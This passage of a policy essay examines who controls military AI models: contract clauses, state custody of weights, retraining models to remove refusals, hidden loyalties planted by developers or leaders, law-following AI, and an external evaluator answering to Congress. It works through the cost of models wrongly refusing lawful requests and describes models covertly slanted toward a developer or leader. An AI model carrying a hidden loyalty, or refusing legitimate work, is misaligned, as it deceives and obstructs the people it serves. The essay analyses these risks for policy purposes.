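Limits on staff should cover what they can learn as well as what they can change, because a sudden rise in questions about one port might reveal that an operation is about to start. The definitions in the GSA clause reflect this kind of risk by including records of AI use that, alone or together, reveal the government's nonpublic activities or priorities.

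Training records remain the hardest thing to get. The GSA clause gives a small advantage to models whose developers publish everything, including the training data. Contractors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of these models, but they do for models with published weights and private training data. Few if any frontier developers would publish their training data to gain that advantage.

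### A force that never refuses

Nearly everything in the table moves control from the developer to the state. In practice, "the state" means a president or prime minister, a defence minister and the officers they appoint. If they hold the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing. If the developer's staff have left, fewer outsiders can see how the executive uses it.

The result could be the singular loyalty that Davidson and colleagues warned about. Suppose a president who has lost an election wants a list of everyone likely to organise protests. Compiling it used to take hundreds of analysts, some of whom might have resigned or told a journalist. With an obedient model, a few technicians might do it in a day.

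The case for letting elected leaders decide is still strong. Hegseth and Michael objected to a company being able to hold up an operation. Voters cannot dismiss a company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in August that a firm may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If each supplier set its own limits, an army's conduct would also vary with whose model it used.

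Thayer defends only lawful operations, and he agreed with Judge Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. So he and Amodei disagree only about who decides what is lawful during an operation, and what to do when the law has not caught up.

Amodei's argument about surveillance rests on the second point. American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. When people had to read such records, an agency could examine only a limited number of lives. A model can combine the records for a whole city, although legislators never voted to allow that. His other limit, on autonomous weapons, exists mainly because current models are not reliable enough, so a better model could remove the reason for it.

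A developer's refusal is nevertheless a weak and erratic check. Anthropic could not enforce its limits on a static deployment. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." Having several suppliers protects the state against any one of them, but it also lets a leader choose the most compliant. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

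History gives little reason to rely on companies either. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph firms secretly let the National Security Agency and its predecessors copy international telegrams without warrants, in an operation known as SHAMROCK. The firms could have refused at any time. Congressional investigators exposed the programme, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring court approval for much intelligence surveillance inside the United States.

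An essay in Lawfare suggests testing one's principles by imagining a different president and company. A future president might want to stop buying from xAI, for example, if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Someone who wants Anthropic to have a veto has to accept one for companies with quite different values. The essay adds that AI analysis of public information might help intelligence agencies find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties.

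ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that Congress should settle these questions, rather than leaving them to pressure from the executive or private contract terms. Tillipman largely agrees. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration, so a leader could not avoid it by changing vendors. But legislation is slow. Claude had been on classified networks for two years before the Senate committee finished its draft rules, and those were still not law six months later.

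### AI that follows the law

Some researchers want the models themselves to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that developers design agents to obey a core set of laws even when the person in charge tells them not to. They wanted to avoid "AI henchmen," agents loyal to a principal and willing to break the law for them. Davidson and colleagues likewise recommended that developers prohibit help with a coup, both in their rules for their models and in their terms for government customers.

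In principle this fits an "any lawful use" contract, since the government has no right to unlawful use. The practical problem is mistaken refusals. Suppose an army sends a model a million requests, of which 100 are unlawful. The model refuses 90 of those, but also one in every 1,000 lawful requests. That makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals, so only about one refusal in twelve is right:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

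Commanders would soon treat refusals as faults and demand their removal. A shorter list of forbidden acts could work better if it were limited to flagrant ones, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote or firing on a peaceful crowd. To use invented figures, if the model refused only 60 of the unlawful requests but wrongly refused just one in 100,000 of about a million lawful ones, 60 of its roughly 70 refusals would be right.

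Similarly, American military law requires soldiers to presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A model can meet that standard without having to resolve the finer points of surveillance law.

A model could refuse a task without vetoing it. It would decline and record the request, and an officer could still do the work by hand and take responsibility for it. This would restore some of the human reluctance that automation removes. It would also answer part of Michael's complaint, because no one would have to telephone the company. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles would still need an exemption, since a delay of even a few seconds might be too long.

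It is harder to decide who should tell the model what the law is. If it accepts whatever the government's lawyers write, a leader needs only a compliant lawyer to make it follow an unlawful order. In 2002 the US Justice Department issued legal opinions approving brutal interrogation methods, and later withdrew the opinions. If the model instead interprets the law itself, its developer gains influence over the armed forces and could train it to present the developer's preferences as legal judgements. A short public list of rules written by the legislature would reduce both risks. Someone would still have to check that the delivered model follows the list and that nobody has retrained it since.

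### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation wants that checking done outside the executive branch. Officials may want to catch a model that favours its developer, but they have little reason to look for one that favours them. They also have great power over the companies through contracts, export licences for chips, antitrust cases and the security approvals that a product needs before agencies can buy it.

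Officials may not have to apply pressure. Companies in regulated industries learn to anticipate what a regulator wants, and a developer whose contract depends on a test will train its model to please whoever runs the test. The foundation gives the example of Biden White House officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that point.

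The GSA clause gives the government a power that protects the state from slanted models but also lets its leaders demand a slant of their own. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much better than the drafts but still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor".

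The need to keep some test questions secret makes this tension worse. GSA's June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret until it used them to justify action against a contractor. That would have prevented anyone outside the government from knowing whether a benchmark measured hidden loyalties or political agreement. If an evaluator outside the executive held the questions, developers still could not prepare for them, and officials could not quietly rewrite them.

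In the foundation's proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest placing the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. They also mention reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, report to Congress and publish what it could.

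They argue that developers might welcome this, because a company could tell an official who asked for a hidden loyalty that the evaluator would find it. Audits are not yet good enough to guarantee that, but the proposal would still make such a request riskier for both the official and the company, because the evaluator might find the loyalty.

Other weaknesses are political. Congress may ignore an unwelcome report if the president's party holds the majority. The evaluator would also need staff with security clearances to examine the model versions used on classified networks, and the executive controls most clearances. A law could guarantee access to the weights and records, but an administration might delay that access for months.

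### Requirements that work in both directions

A hidden loyalty in a model leaves much the same traces whether a company's chief executive or a president asked for it. Training records and deep audits therefore guard against both, provided that someone outside the company and the executive branch can examine them. If only the defence ministry sees the results, they protect the state from the developer but do not protect anyone against abuse by the ministry.

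Contracts now require the supplier to report what it changes. A law could also require the ministry to tell the evaluator when its own staff retrain a model or rewrite its standing instructions. With a register of hashes, the evaluator could spot an unreported copy, at least when inspectors had access to the computers running it.

Transferring a model's weights to the state creates the sharpest conflict, because it is the best protection against a cut-off but also gives leaders a model they can alter without asking anyone. A state could keep the protection and reduce the danger by letting the armed forces hold and run the weights, but requiring approval for retraining from two authorities that do not report to the same person. The armed forces could keep using the existing version in an emergency, so a dispute over approval would not leave soldiers without a model.

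On-site staff present a similar choice. A developer's engineers can interfere with a system, but they can also notice that somebody is using it to track judges, so sending them away would mean losing possible witnesses. It makes sense to take away their power to change anything while protecting their right to report a crime to the evaluator or a court.

Dividing work among suppliers helps against both dangers only while the division lasts. During that time, a leader who wants an obedient force has to alter several models. That protection disappears if one minister can move every unit to the most compliant company in a month. A standby supplier and an exit test are meant to make switching suppliers easier, so they also make this move easier. Requiring the government to notify Congress before any such consolidation would slow it down without tying the army to a supplier it distrusts.

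These arrangements depend on officials obeying the law at least some of the time. A leader who ignores courts and legislators can order technicians to secretly copy the weights and retrain the model. Enough technicians would have to agree to do this, knowing that it was illegal.
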